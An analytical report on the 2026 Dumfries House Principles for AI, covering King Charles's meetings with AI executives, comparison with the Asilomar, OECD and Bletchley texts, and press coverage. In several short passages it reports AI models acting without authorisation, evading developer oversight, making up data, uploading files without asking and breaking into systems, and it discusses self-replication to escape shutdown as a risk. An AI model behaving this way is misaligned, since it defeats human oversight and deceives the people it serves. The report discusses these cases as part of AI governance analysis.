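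None of them promised to slow down on their own, and Amodei's plan needed other companies and governments to join in.

President Trump dismissed the idea, although he signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies later that month. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed the idea. Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run AI models, so it could lose a lot of business in a slowdown. That doesn't make Huang wrong, and supporters of a slowdown had interests too, since one that applied to everyone might protect the leading companies.

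Pressure also came from outside the industry. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that AI development needed global coordination. After Coxon's resignation, lawmakers in Washington began to discuss stronger federal oversight.

The King's meeting can hardly have been a response to all this, because planning was already well advanced. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* described the plans on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. But by the time the guests arrived in Scotland, the question of whether people could keep control of AI was in the news every day. On 16 September, the day before the meeting, OpenAI reported six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, in which its models had acted without authorisation, evaded oversight, made up data and uploaded a file without asking the user.

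### The meeting on 17 September

The organisers planned for about 30 guests. Before the event was announced, a person familiar with the plans gave Politico three names: Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. A royal official told Politico that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate".

Huang and Hassabis attended. OpenAI sent Sarah Friar, its finance chief, and the British government sent Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Buckingham Palace said it expected someone from Anthropic but did not say who. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that civic leaders also attended. The Associated Press report of the meeting does not mention Benanti, Amodei or Altman among the guests, though they may have been there. If Amodei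 and Altman were absent, the best-known guest in the debate over the slowdown was its leading opponent.

The King opened the meeting with a speech that was much less neutral than the official had suggested. He called the substance and pace of AI's development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He wanted the guests to urgently consider the "existential dangers" of the technology falling into the wrong hands, and asked, "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" Excerpts given to reporters in advance also included a line telling the executives that people who value humanity were "anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny".

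These are plainly opinions, but the King stayed within a monarch's right to warn by not taking a side in the industry's own dispute. He named no company or country and did not ask anyone to slow down, so both Amodei and Huang could have agreed with nearly all of what he said.

The speech also conflated two dangers. "Falling into the wrong hands" describes misuse, in which an AI obeys someone who wants something terrible. Losing "control of our destiny" suggests that nobody would be in charge. The two dangers need different remedies, because restricting who can use a powerful model helps against criminals and hostile states but does little about a model that evades its developer's oversight, as some of OpenAI's models had just done.

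He then asked the guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI's development, how to harness its benefits "with safety at its heart", and how to build "international cooperation and consensus" around that aim. He said their job was both to advance the technology and to keep it in the service of "humanity, community and the natural world".

Huang spoke after the King and repeated his view that safety is up to each company, which should test its products properly before release. If a product is not safe enough, he said, "we should hold it back and keep engineering". He added, "We've always done that and we should continue to do that."

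This rule works only if the developer knows that the product is unsafe and the danger begins only when the product goes on sale. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because a model can act in the world while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. Huang's "always" is also hard to accept for the industry as a whole. The day before, one of the companies at the meeting had published a list of things its models had done that they should not have.

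Gioino concluded that the split in the industry left the King's appeal for international consensus "without a clear path to actually happening". This was a fair judgement of the slowdown, on which the two sides were far apart. But the day's official aim was much more modest. The palace said the talks were meant to "advance thinking" on principles that industry leaders, experts and the wider public could champion. People who disagree about how fast to develop AI can still agree on principles, particularly if those principles barely address speed.

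### Eleven weeks of confidential talks

The Ditchley Foundation says that the guests considered in September whether they could champion a set of principles together, and that the text then "evolved through further confidential discussions". The text was published just over eleven weeks after the meeting. The OECD took about a year to go from deciding to form an expert group to adopting its principles. Ditchley could move faster because it did not need the formal consent of dozens of governments.

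Technology companies, government, universities, civil society and philanthropy took part. Ditchley names six of the companies and refers to the rest only as "other major technology companies". It names no university, charity or government department as a contributor, and no individual as a drafter. Its announcement quotes John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, but doesn't say whether Lazar worked on the text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "civil society" included trade unions or only research institutes that work closely with the companies. Unions and campaigners had complained in 2023 that Bletchley shut them out, and the announcement doesn't show whether Ditchley did any better.

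All six named companies are American or, like London-based Google DeepMind, belong to American groups. The unnamed companies may have included a Chinese developer, but Ditchley would have had good reason to mention one. The King had asked for international consensus, and the Associated Press described the safety debate as centred on American companies and their competition with Chinese rivals. Ditchley also had experience of involving Chinese participants, having included them in its discussion before the Bletchley summit.

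The announcement says Ditchley "facilitated" the discussions, which could mean anything from arranging the meetings to writing the whole text and asking for comments. Ditchley has not said how many meetings there were, whether anyone voted, or what counted as agreement. It has published no drafts or record of objections.

This makes it impossible to judge how much the companies influenced the result. Suppose an early draft had asked developers to slow down when safety research fell behind, and one company had insisted on removing the line. The published text would look the same as if nobody had suggested it. A company may also have argued for a tougher sentence and lost, and it would get no credit for that.

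There is a reasonable case for keeping the talks private while they were going on. Executives of rival companies can float an idea or concede a point more easily if it won't be in the newspapers the next morning, and in the autumn of 2026 it very likely would have been. Now that the talks are over, Ditchley could publish a summary of the main disagreements without attributing views to anyone.

The only official hint of conflict is the King's remark at the reception that there had been some disagreement along the way, though he didn't say about what. The slowdown is the obvious guess, since Anthropic and Nvidia both took part. The wording of the second principle, that prudence at the frontier is common sense, would fit that guess, because Amodei could read it as support for going more slowly and Huang could read it as a description of what a careful company does anyway. But everyone may have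 liked the sentence from the start, and the disagreement may have been about something else, such as copyright or energy use.

The principles include some of what the King asked for in September: people and the environment are in the third principle, and safety is in the seventh. None of the ten headlines is about international cooperation, which he also asked for. The King had used the word "existential" about misuse, whereas ABC News reports that the principles call on developers to address AI's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". The published text therefore covers a danger that Huang, in his September answer, had largely left to each company's engineers.

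Ditchley says the principles cannot answer every important philosophical question. Its examples are AI's "ultimate form" and how people's sense of themselves might change once humans are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. Leaving these questions open was probably wise, because thirty people from business, government and religion would not have settled them in eleven weeks, or with much more time. But AI's ultimate form is partly a practical matter. Companies are deciding now what to build, and the principles give them no guidance on whether to build superintelligence.

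### The reception on 4 December

Ditchley published the principles on a Friday, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace the same day for the people who had worked on them. ABC News reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were there, and Ditchley's announcement also lists participants from Microsoft and Amazon. Prime Minister Burnham, who had told a parliamentary committee on the Monday that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", also attended. A photograph in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) shows Burnham with the King and Hassabis.

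In their reports that day, the Associated Press and Reuters did not say that Huang, Altman, Amodei or Musk was at the palace, but neither agency printed a guest list, so the four may have attended. Hassabis is the only leader of a major AI developer whom both agencies quote on the principles.

The King told his guests that the issue of responsible development had become "even more acute" since September. He said that technological progress and human values were "not opposing forces" and could develop in harmony. He had made a similar point at Dumfries House, where he said nobody should think about innovation apart from "the wider systems" that everyone relies on.

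In the most striking part of the speech, as The Straits Times reported it, the King said that decisions and their consequences would remain with human beings and that "the future, ultimately, will remain ours to shape". This was more confident than anything he had said in September. Eleven weeks earlier he had asked the companies for reassurance on this point, and it is not clear what had reassured him. The principles can state that people ought to stay in charge, but they can't ensure it. Four days before the reception, Burnham had warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The kindest reading is that the King was describing a responsibility rather than predicting an outcome.

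He was less calm about timing, and hoped that the relationships formed during the work would continue and lead to "the more rapid and practical implementation of these principles", because "clearly we have little time to lose". Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, likewise called this "the beginning not the end of the AI story", and said that the foundation would continue to support international efforts with a range of partners. Neither set a date for putting the principles into practice or said who would be responsible for doing so.

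### Did the companies agree to the principles?

News reports on 4 and 5 December described the companies' role differently. Constantin wrote that the principles were "drawn up with" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times used "developed with". Both phrases match Ditchley's account. The headline on the Reuters report went a little further and described the King and "tech giants" as setting out the principles together, which suggested that the companies were joint authors.

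Faisal went further still and called them rules "agreed with" Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. That can mean that the people in the talks agreed on a text, or that their companies agreed to follow it. In the body of the article, Faisal wrote that the principles were agreed with "people from" the companies, which supports the first meaning, and noted that there was no list of signatories. The headline left out "people from", so someone who read only the headline would reasonably have thought that the three companies had accepted a set of rules.

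The public evidence for each company is thinner than such headlines suggest:

| Company | Representative reported at the September meeting | Named by Ditchley as a contributor | Quoted in Ditchley's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar | Yes | Yes, George Osborne |
| Anthropic | Someone whom the palace did not name | Yes | No |
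| Microsoft | None | Yes | No |
| Amazon | None | Yes | No |

Microsoft and Amazon may have joined after September, or they may have been at Dumfries House without reporters mentioning it. All that is known about their involvement is that they are on a list of companies whose people took part.

The companies' staff contributed to the text, and at least four of the companies sent someone to celebrate it, but no company is known to have signed it or promised to follow it. OpenAI has gone furthest by welcoming the principles in Ditchley's announcement. Osborne said there that those building AI must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", which is close to what Altman had written in September. This would be quite a strong promise if OpenAI made it a rule, but Osborne presented it as a responsibility that everyone in the industry shares and did not say what OpenAI would do differently.

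Any private assurances the companies may have given during the talks are of little use to customers, regulators or journalists, who cannot read them. Any of the six could remove the doubt by publicly adopting the principles in its own name, as all six did with the White House commitments in 2023.

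## The ten principles set beside the earlier texts

Most of the ten headlines have a close counterpart in at least one earlier text. The practical implications under them contain more that is new, especially on decisions that should stay with people and uses of AI that governments should jointly rule out. News reports quote the headlines word for word but mostly paraphrase the practical implications. A comparison can therefore cover the exact wording of the headlines but only the substance of the implications, because a "must" in a summary may have been a "should" in the original.

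### Decisions that stay with people

The fifth headline is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". In Faisal's summary, a human must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom, and simply approving whatever the software proposes is not enough. None of the three earlier texts contains a rule this firm.

The closest Asilomar principle lets people choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. A health ministry could let AI refuse patients treatment and still comply with that principle, but not with the Dumfries House text. The OECD's recommendation of safeguards such as human oversight is also less demanding, because a supervisor who watches a thousand automated decisions a day and steps in when one looks odd is overseeing decisions without making them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* only lists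 "appropriate human oversight" among many subjects that need attention.

However, the new rule covers far fewer decisions. Faisal's list leaves out loans, school places, welfare payments and job applications, where a refusal can change someone's life. The OECD's principles apply to all of these. The drafters seem to have chosen a strict rule for a few decisions over a loose one for many, which is sensible if they wanted anyone to be able to notice a breach.

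The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". The principle's headline is narrower, since it concerns accountability and applies only where the stakes are ultimate. Accountability is different from control. A minister can answer for a decision she never saw, and a passenger can stop a train with the emergency brake without having decided where it goes. The practical implications require a person to make the gravest decisions, which is much narrower than a promise that people will always control AI.

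The rule on killing resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge and goes well beyond the Asilomar principle, under which states need only avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, two weeks before Ditchley published the principles, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for such weapons after 13 years of discussion, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

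Those experts will have to define a human decision to kill, and the Dumfries House rule gives them only a starting point. One officer might study a video feed and approve a strike on one truck. Another might approve a six-hour patrol, during which a drone attacks anything it recognises as a tank. Both officers made a decision, but in the second case nobody decided to kill the particular crew that died. The requirement for more than a sign-off probably rules out the patrol, though an army that relied on such drones would surely argue that approving the mission was enough of a decision.

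The earlier standard for courts was the Asilomar principle on auditable explanations. Read literally, it would let a machine convict someone as long as a person could check its reasoning. The new rule doesn't allow that. But software in court is more likely to advise, for example by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend so that a judge can use the score in deciding on bail. A judge who can't find out why the score is high can only trust it or ignore it. The new rule therefore depends on the old one, because without an explanation the judge may do little more than approve what the software produced.

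Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that the practical implications also include letting people appeal to a human against serious decisions in which AI played a part. This is more specific than the OECD's principle that people harmed by an AI system should have enough information to challenge its output. The OECD doesn't specify who should hear the challenge, so a company could pass it to another program.

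The appeal is less new in law. European and British data protection rules already let people ask for a human to review a decision that seriously affects them if a computer made it on its own. The Dumfries House passage also covers decisions in which AI was merely involved, so a patient could appeal even if a doctor had taken part in the decision. That would have been a useful addition to those laws, but as a principle it doesn't give anyone a right that a court would recognise.

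### Power

The fourth headline, "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", is general enough to fit a code of conduct for almost any profession, but its practical implications give it more force. Faisal reports that, under them, no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI. According to a related passage, technical power gives no right to govern.

Two of the Asilomar principles addressed similar concerns. Under one, the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. The other was that superintelligence should be for all humanity. Both concern AI that did not exist in 2017. The wording of the new passages is no tougher, but they are stronger in practice because they are not limited to future AI and can apply to the companies as they are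 now.

The OECD expects AI actors to respect democratic values and the rule of law. A company that used AI to rig an election would violate that principle. But a company can become extremely powerful without breaking a law or interfering with a vote if hospitals, banks and ministries all come to depend on its models. The OECD's principles offer little guidance on that problem. Nor does the Bletchley Declaration, which mostly discusses what AI might do rather than who would own it.

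Staff of six of the companies with the most power of this kind contributed to the new text. This may mean less than it seems, because "unchecked" is vague. Every one of the companies has shareholders, pays taxes and can be taken to court, so each could say that its power is already checked. A more useful standard would be whether anyone outside the company could stop it from doing something dangerous, and how quickly. By that standard the checks in Britain are weak, because the British AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the company agrees.

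Applying the principle to countries is harder still. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world in AI would rarely describe its aim as unchecked power, but its rivals might. The accounts of the text don't explain who should check power between states.

The passage about governing plainly applies to executives who might think that building the most important technology of the age entitles them to decide how others live. It could also apply to AI systems. If a future system could manage an economy better than any finance minister, someone would suggest letting it. The principle gives a reason to refuse, because being good at a job is not the same as having the authority to do it. Voters already apply this idea to people, and wouldn't let the country's best economist take office without an appointment or an election. None of the earlier texts applies it to AI.

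### Prudence and red lines

The second headline, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", is one of the weakest of the ten. Hardly anyone would dispute it, and it doesn't specify how much prudence is enough. At Bletchley, governments at least identified who was responsible, saying that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The Asilomar principle on risk used "must" and called for efforts to reduce a danger in proportion to its expected impact.

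The fuller text is firmer. The Associated Press reports that it requires developers to address AI's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Of the three earlier texts, only the Asilomar list uses the word "existential". The word matters because humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed a million people, whereas an existential disaster would be permanent. A developer who takes the risk of permanent disaster seriously has reason to accept much longer delays. Still, a company could claim to be addressing the risk by hiring a few more safety researchers.

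The practical implications also envisage international red lines on biological weapons, AI that replicates itself, and attacks on critical systems. This is the largest step beyond the earlier texts on extreme risks. Researchers at Asilomar wanted strict control of self-copying systems, but not a ban. Governments at Bletchley were "especially" concerned about biotechnology and cybersecurity but proposed no red lines. The closest earlier parallel is the plan ministers made in Seoul in 2024 to define thresholds for severe risk, but the next summit dropped it.

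However, the principles endorse international red lines without setting them. Companies can't set international rules, so this part of the text is in effect addressed to governments, which did not issue it. The companies could adopt the same limits themselves in the meantime, but none has announced that it will do so because of the principles.

Each red line would also need much more work before anyone could enforce it. Biological weapons are already illegal under a treaty from the 1970s, so a red line for AI adds something only if it applies earlier, to a model that could help someone make such a weapon. But a model good enough to help a vaccine researcher may also contain a lot of information that would help an attacker. Governments would have to decide whether to forbid models that contain such information, developers' refusal to install safeguards, or only the act of helping.

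The worry about replication is that a system could copy itself to a computer without permission and keep running after its developer tries to turn it off. But cloud services routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises and shut them down later, and nobody is worried about that. A workable rule would probably depend on whether the copying was authorised, and investigators would need records of where each copy ran.

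A ban on attacking critical systems looks simplest because a power cut is easy to notice, but a government might object if the ban covered its own agencies. States conduct cyber operations against each other, rarely admit it, and may want to keep that option. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover accidents. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real computer systems without being told to, and the organisations affected may not much care whether a break-in was intended.

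### Progress, the environment and who bears the cost

The first headline calls AI "an essential engine of human progress", which implies that progress depends on it. In the copy of the Bletchley declaration published by Digital Watch, the governments wrote only that AI "has the potential to transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity", which leaves open whether it will. The Asilomar list started from the goal that researchers should create beneficial intelligence, and did not predict whether they would succeed.

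The word "essential" matters in the argument over slowing AI development. If AI is essential to progress, each month of delay postpones cures and prosperity, and a company could cite the first headline whenever someone cited the second, on prudence. The two are compatible, because AI can be essential and still be dangerous to develop too fast, but the headlines don't show how to balance them.

Under the third headline, AI "must serve human beings and the environment". The OECD had already linked people and the planet in 2019. Its "should" is weaker than "must", but it gives examples of benefit, such as reducing inequality and protecting natural environments. Neither Asilomar nor Bletchley gives the environment the same prominence as people. D'Cruz writes for the King's Foundation that the principles recognise the importance of "drawing on the wisdom of the natural world" and on knowledge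 from different communities and cultures. This is recognisably the King's outlook, but it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

The eighth headline, "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly", is more useful because it adds burdens. The Asilomar principles on shared benefit and shared prosperity covered only the gains, and governments at Bletchley likewise wanted AI's opportunities to reach everyone. Faisal reports that the burdens include AI's use of energy, water and land, which tend to fall on people who live near data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run the models. These people may have to live with noise and higher demand for water even though the customers are on another continent.

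Thesis9 reports that the Dumfries House Principles acknowledge growing local opposition to data centres. They warn that infrastructure built without community engagement, or in ways that harm the environment, may not be sustainable "environmentally or politically". None of the earlier texts mentions data centres or the people who live beside them.

The passage is weaker than a requirement for local consent, which would let residents refuse. A company can engage with residents by holding a public meeting and then build exactly what it had planned. The passage also predicts what will happen to careless developers, but leaves it to them to act on that prediction. This may persuade a company that has just lost a planning dispute, but it is less helpful to a poor district with little political influence, where a developer could ignore residents without consequences.

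A reasonable argument against giving residents a veto is that almost every kind of infrastructure burdens the people near it, and a country in which every district could refuse power lines or hospitals would struggle to build either. But residents could be given something between a veto and a meeting, such as binding limits on water use or a share of the revenue. Sharing burdens fairly would seem to require some measure of this kind, though the published accounts of the principles don't indicate which.

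### Safety, honesty and the physical world

The seventh headline, that AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design", has the most precedents. The Asilomar list, as LegiScan reproduces it, calls for AI systems to be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The OECD also covers a system's whole life, from planning to retirement. The new headline has no equivalent of "verifiably", and "by design" emphasizes the design stage. Many faults start there, but a model can also become dangerous years later, when somebody connects it to new tools or finds a way around its safeguards.

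Another Asilomar principle is that if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". This is much easier to apply than "transparent", because after an accident investigators either can explain the system's behaviour or can't. With today's models they often can't, at least not fully, so most developers would fail the 2017 standard if anyone took it literally. Yet a developer could call the same model transparent because it had published a long document about its testing.

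"Honest" is new among the four texts and a useful addition. Transparency mainly concerns what people disclose about a system, but honesty can also describe what the system tells its user, so a developer could be entirely open about a model that is still dishonest. At Bletchley, governments noted the risk of AI's capacity to "generate deceptive content", chiefly meaning fake pictures and text that people might use to fool each other. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its own models had made up data.

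Testing for honesty is difficult but possible. Researchers can give a model a task it can't complete and see whether it admits that it failed. The results would depend on which tasks they chose, and a false answer may be an innocent mistake, so two laboratories could disagree about how honest the same model is. Even so, such tests would be a better basis for judging a company than its own description of its values.

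According to Thesis9, the principles say that children and vulnerable adults need special protection from manipulation by AI. None of the three earlier texts singles out children, though the White House commitments of 2023 mentioned protecting them in passing. The focus on manipulation makes the new passage narrower and easier to test. For example, a regulator could open an account as a 12-year-old, tell a companion chatbot that it is bedtime, and see whether the chatbot pleads with the child to stay.

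Influencing a child is not always manipulation. A tutoring program that praises a pupil for finishing her homework is trying to change her behaviour, and her parents are probably glad. The chatbot's behaviour seems wrong because it exploits a child's loneliness for the company's benefit. The EU's AI Act similarly bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The principle could extend that idea to countries without such a law, if companies chose to follow it there.

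The sixth headline is that the principles "apply to the physical world as well as the digital". Faisal gives robots and self-driving cars as examples. The OECD's definition of an AI system has included effects on physical environments since 2019, so this scope isn't new. Stating it plainly is still useful, because a carmaker then can't claim the principles are only for chatbots.

It creates a puzzle when combined with the rule on killing. A self-driving car may have a fraction of a second to choose between hitting a wall and hitting a pedestrian, too little time for a human to decide. The rule is best read as covering deliberate killing, not a car's attempt to avoid a crash. The people who set the car's priorities would then answer for them. But a warship's automatic defence system also has only seconds to fire at an incoming aircraft, and it is meant to kill. The UN rules will have to deal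 with that case.

### Work and education

The last two headlines are the most hopeful. One is that AI "can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity". According to Faisal's account of the passage under it, AI should create good jobs and protect the entry-level roles where young people start. The Asilomar list had nothing specific about employment. The OECD covers the subject more broadly. It recommends that governments train workers, support those who lose their jobs and give them access to new opportunities, and it includes internationally recognised labour rights among the values that AI actors should respect.

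The mention of entry-level jobs is more specific than any of this, and could be measured by counting the trainees a firm hires each year. It is also awkward for the companies that took part, because junior staff do much of the routine work that AI agents now do more cheaply. The principle would require employers to keep hiring people they could replace. Few would pay for this if their competitors did not, so it is a natural subject for a law or a subsidy.

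This connects to the fifth principle, whether or not the drafters intended it. If people are to decide who goes to prison or gets treatment, they need the skill to disagree with a machine, and they acquire it by doing easier cases first. A hospital that stops training junior radiologists because software reads most scans will save money for some years. Eventually it will have nobody who can tell when the software is wrong, and the human who makes the final decision will only be signing it.

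The tenth headline says that AI "can and should expand" the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people. Faisal reports an emphasis on poorer young people. At Bletchley, governments mentioned education among the public services that AI could improve, and the OECD's recommendations concern the skills people will need for AI more than the use of AI in teaching. The new text is clearer about who should benefit first, but as far as the accounts show, it does not cover who would pay for the computers and connections that poor schools lack. If only well-off pupils can use the best AI tutors, AI will widen the educational gap between them and poorer pupils, which the principle is meant to narrow.

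### What the earlier texts have and this one lacks

Privacy is the most surprising omission. None of the ten headlines mentions it, and neither Faisal nor Thesis9 reports a passage on it. Two of the Asilomar principles deal with personal data, and the OECD and Bletchley texts both include privacy. The King had also asked for its protection in his Bletchley address. An AI company that read its customers' private conversations could still serve people, create good jobs and keep humans in charge of the most serious decisions. Its critics would have to rely on the words "honest" or "transparent", and the company could satisfy both by announcing the practice.

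Human rights are missing from the headlines too. The ninth mentions dignity, and the Ditchley Foundation says that the aim of the September meeting was AI that "serves human dignity and benefits societies". Dignity is the older and deeper idea, since people usually justify human rights by appealing to it. But rights are backed by treaties, courts and decades of decisions about what they require. If a prisoner complains that an AI system violated her right to a fair trial, lawyers know roughly what to look for, whereas an offence to her dignity is a matter of opinion until a court connects it to a right.

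The new text also appears to leave out discrimination. Its headlines use "fairly" to describe how benefits and burdens should be distributed, whereas the OECD covers non-discrimination and the Bletchley Declaration lists "bias mitigation". *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* finds an emerging consensus on seven values, including privacy, explainability, robustness and fairness. The Dumfries House headlines don't name privacy or explainability, and robustness can only be inferred from "safe". The drafters did not necessarily reject any of these values. They may have thought that existing laws cover privacy and discrimination well enough and that a five-page document should concentrate on what is new. That would be defensible, but a reader who knows only the new list would get a poor idea of the harms AI already causes.

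The Asilomar and OECD texts both cover research funding, but no headline in the Dumfries House Principles does. No headline covers racing between developers either. The Asilomar principle on racing called for developers to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety, whereas each company can practise "prudence" alone. The companies spent September arguing over whether to slow down together, so it would have been surprising if they had all agreed to a sentence about racing. The omission is still a loss, because rivals can overtake a company that is prudent on its own.

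The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement covered both systems that improve themselves and systems that copy themselves, but the reported Dumfries House red line covers only copying. Self-improvement is the more pressing concern in 2026 because companies already use AI to build their next models, and a system could become much more capable without making an unauthorised copy. A general duty to address existential risks might cover self-improvement, but it doesn't specify when a company should stop and ask for help.

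Nothing in the accounts of the text concerns compensation. The appeal to a human might reverse a bad decision, but it can't restore the months that someone spent in prison because of it. Officials are also under much less pressure if they only have to explain a mistake than if their employer has to pay for it. Brazil's government addressed compensation more directly in a bill of May 2023, whose principles, as listed by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, include "full reparation for damage" alongside accountability and responsibility.

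### One hospital under four texts

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a hospital has ten intensive care beds and fourteen patients who need one. A program estimates how much each patient would benefit, ranks them, and refuses the four at the bottom. One of the four is a 58-year-old woman who dies two days later, and her family wants to know whether the hospital did anything wrong.

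The Asilomar principles allow the arrangement, because the hospital's managers chose to delegate the decision to software and humans chose the goal of saving as many lives as possible. The family's best argument rests on the principle that it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm. If the supplier can't explain why the system ranked the woman twelfth, the system has fallen short of that principle. However, the list covers the duties of designers and builders more than those of a hospital that buys their product, and the stricter principle on auditable explanations applies only to courts, so the family could identify a breach by the supplier but hardly one by the hospital.

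Under the OECD's recommendation, the hospital and the supplier are both AI actors with responsibilities. Staff should have made the woman or her family aware that AI was involved and given them enough information to challenge the ranking. The hospital should also have kept records that would let someone trace what happened and arranged human oversight, though it did not have to let a person make the decision. Several of these duties are easy to check. If nobody told the family about the software, that was a breach in any ordinary sense. The hospital could reply that a full explanation was not "feasible and useful" in an emergency.

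The Bletchley Declaration is almost no help to the family. Its signatories were governments, which undertook to study risks and develop policies but made no commitments about how intensive care units should be run. A program that ranks patients also probably isn't frontier AI, although it might be built on a model that is. If the hospital's country did nothing about AI in medicine, the family could accuse its government of neglecting fairness and human oversight, but the government could answer that it was still considering an approach suited to its national circumstances.

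The Dumfries House Principles fit this case clearly better than the three earlier texts. They require a person to make any decision to deny care, which includes refusing an intensive care bed. Here the program made the decision, and nobody needs technical expertise to see that this was a breach. The family should also have been able to appeal to a person. The principles' weakness is that it's unclear whom they bind. The headline doesn't mention hospitals, this hospital took no part in the drafting, and the supplier may never have heard of Ditchley.

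The case becomes harder if the hospital has the program send its list to a doctor, who clicks "approve" after twenty seconds. Formally a human has decided, but this looks like a mere sign-off. To prove that, the family would want to know how long doctors spend on each list, what information they see besides the rank, and how often they change the order. If they had accepted all of the last 400 lists unchanged, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the program might be very good, and a doctor who agrees after careful thought leaves the same record as one who never looked.

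The hospital could make a doctor's decision more than a formality, for example by having the doctor assess the patients before seeing the ranking or write down a reason for each refusal. Somebody else would have to hear any appeal within the hour, because a patient who needs a ventilator tonight can't wait three weeks for a review. The principle leaves all of this open. A health regulator could turn it into rules fairly easily, which is perhaps its most promising use.

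Sending only refusals to a doctor would not solve the problem. With ten beds, giving one patient a place means refusing another, so whoever controls the approvals also controls the refusals. In many other settings, it is a good design to have software approve the easy applications and a person examine anyone it would turn down.

The principle also faces a serious objection. If the program predicts more accurately than doctors who will benefit from intensive care, a hospital that insists on human judgement may lose patients whom the program would have saved. Doctors get tired, favour people like themselves and make different decisions from one shift to the next. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors should prefer the Asilomar rule, which lets the hospital delegate the decision.

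The best answer is that the ranking depends on more than prediction. Someone has to decide whether to count lives or years of life, whether a parent of young children should have priority, and how much to discount the chances of a disabled patient. Better data can't settle these questions, and a patient is entitled to hear the answer from someone who can be held responsible for it. But this argument shows only that people should set the policy, not that a doctor should have the final word on every case. A hospital with a published, democratically approved policy and an accurate program could reasonably ask what the doctor adds. One reply is that a doctor can notice what the program wasn't built to consider, such as a mistake in the patient's notes. Hospitals would have to measure whether this saves more lives than doctors' errors lose.

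### The four texts compared

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | OECD, 2019 (revised 2024) | Bletchley, 2023 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest decisions | Humans choose whether to delegate | Human oversight | Oversight listed as an issue | Stronger: a human must decide |
| Challenging a decision | Auditable explanation in court | Information to challenge an output | Nothing specific | More specific: appeal to a person |
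| Concentrated power | Must not subvert civic processes | Respect for law and democracy | Little | Stronger: no unchecked power |
| Extreme risks | Strict measures, effort in proportion to risk | Override and shutdown mechanisms | Concern about catastrophic harm | Stronger: international red lines |
| Honesty and transparency | Possible to find out why harm occurred | Disclosure and plain explanations | Both transparency and deceptive content listed | "Honest" is new, the rest vaguer |
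| Children | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | New: protection from manipulation |
| Environment | Nothing specific | Environmental sustainability | AI as a help with climate | More specific: data centres, water, land |
| Work | Shared prosperity | Training, social protection, labour rights | Little | More specific on entry-level jobs, weaker on rights |
| Education | Nothing specific | Skills for AI | Named as a use for AI | More specific: the young and disadvantaged |
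| Privacy | Two principles | Included | Included | No headline |
| Human rights | Included | Included | Included | No headline, dignity instead |
| Racing | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners | Nothing specific | Cooperation between governments | Weaker: prudence only |
| Self-improving AI | Strict control | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Weaker: reported red line covers copying |
| Who has to act | Mostly researchers and developers | AI actors and governments | Mostly governments | Nobody named in the headlines |

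## 4 to 6 December 2026: how the press covered the principles

Most people who heard about the principles that weekend did so through a news report, and many will have read only the headline. This section compares fifteen articles, nine from Friday 4 December, five from Saturday and one from Sunday. They contain only eleven separate accounts, because some outlets shared text. Newsday and The New Indian Express reprinted the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. In Pakistan, The News International's *King Charles and tech giants unite on AI principles* (2026) has the same opening as the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two Greek articles, Κομνηνού (2026) in *Βρετανία* and iefimerida.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος θέλει να βάλει κανόνες στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), appeared about a minute apart with the same introductory sentence.

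The reports by The Times, the Guardian, the BBC and Politico are not among the fifteen. The details about them below come from other writers who cite them, so the comparison shows little about the British press as a whole.

### What each outlet made the story

The Associated Press reported that the King and tech leaders had unveiled principles "to head off 'existential risks' of AI". None of the ten headline principles mentions existential risk. The phrase "potential existential risks" appears in the fuller text, as one of the things developers must address. According to the Ditchley Foundation, the principles are meant to build trust in AI by setting out its promise and the duties it creates. The AP therefore presented one passage as the purpose of the whole document, and dropped the word "potential".

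Reuters and Constantin both framed the story around "human-centred AI". This is Ditchley's own description of the principles, so it is accurate but not very independent. One sentence in the Reuters report closely paraphrases Ditchley's announcement without attribution. Ditchley wrote of a "common understanding" that a better future depends on responsible development, with humanity as "the author of the human story". Reuters wrote of a "shared understanding" to the same effect, with humanity as "the author of its own story". A reader would probably take this for the reporter's assessment.

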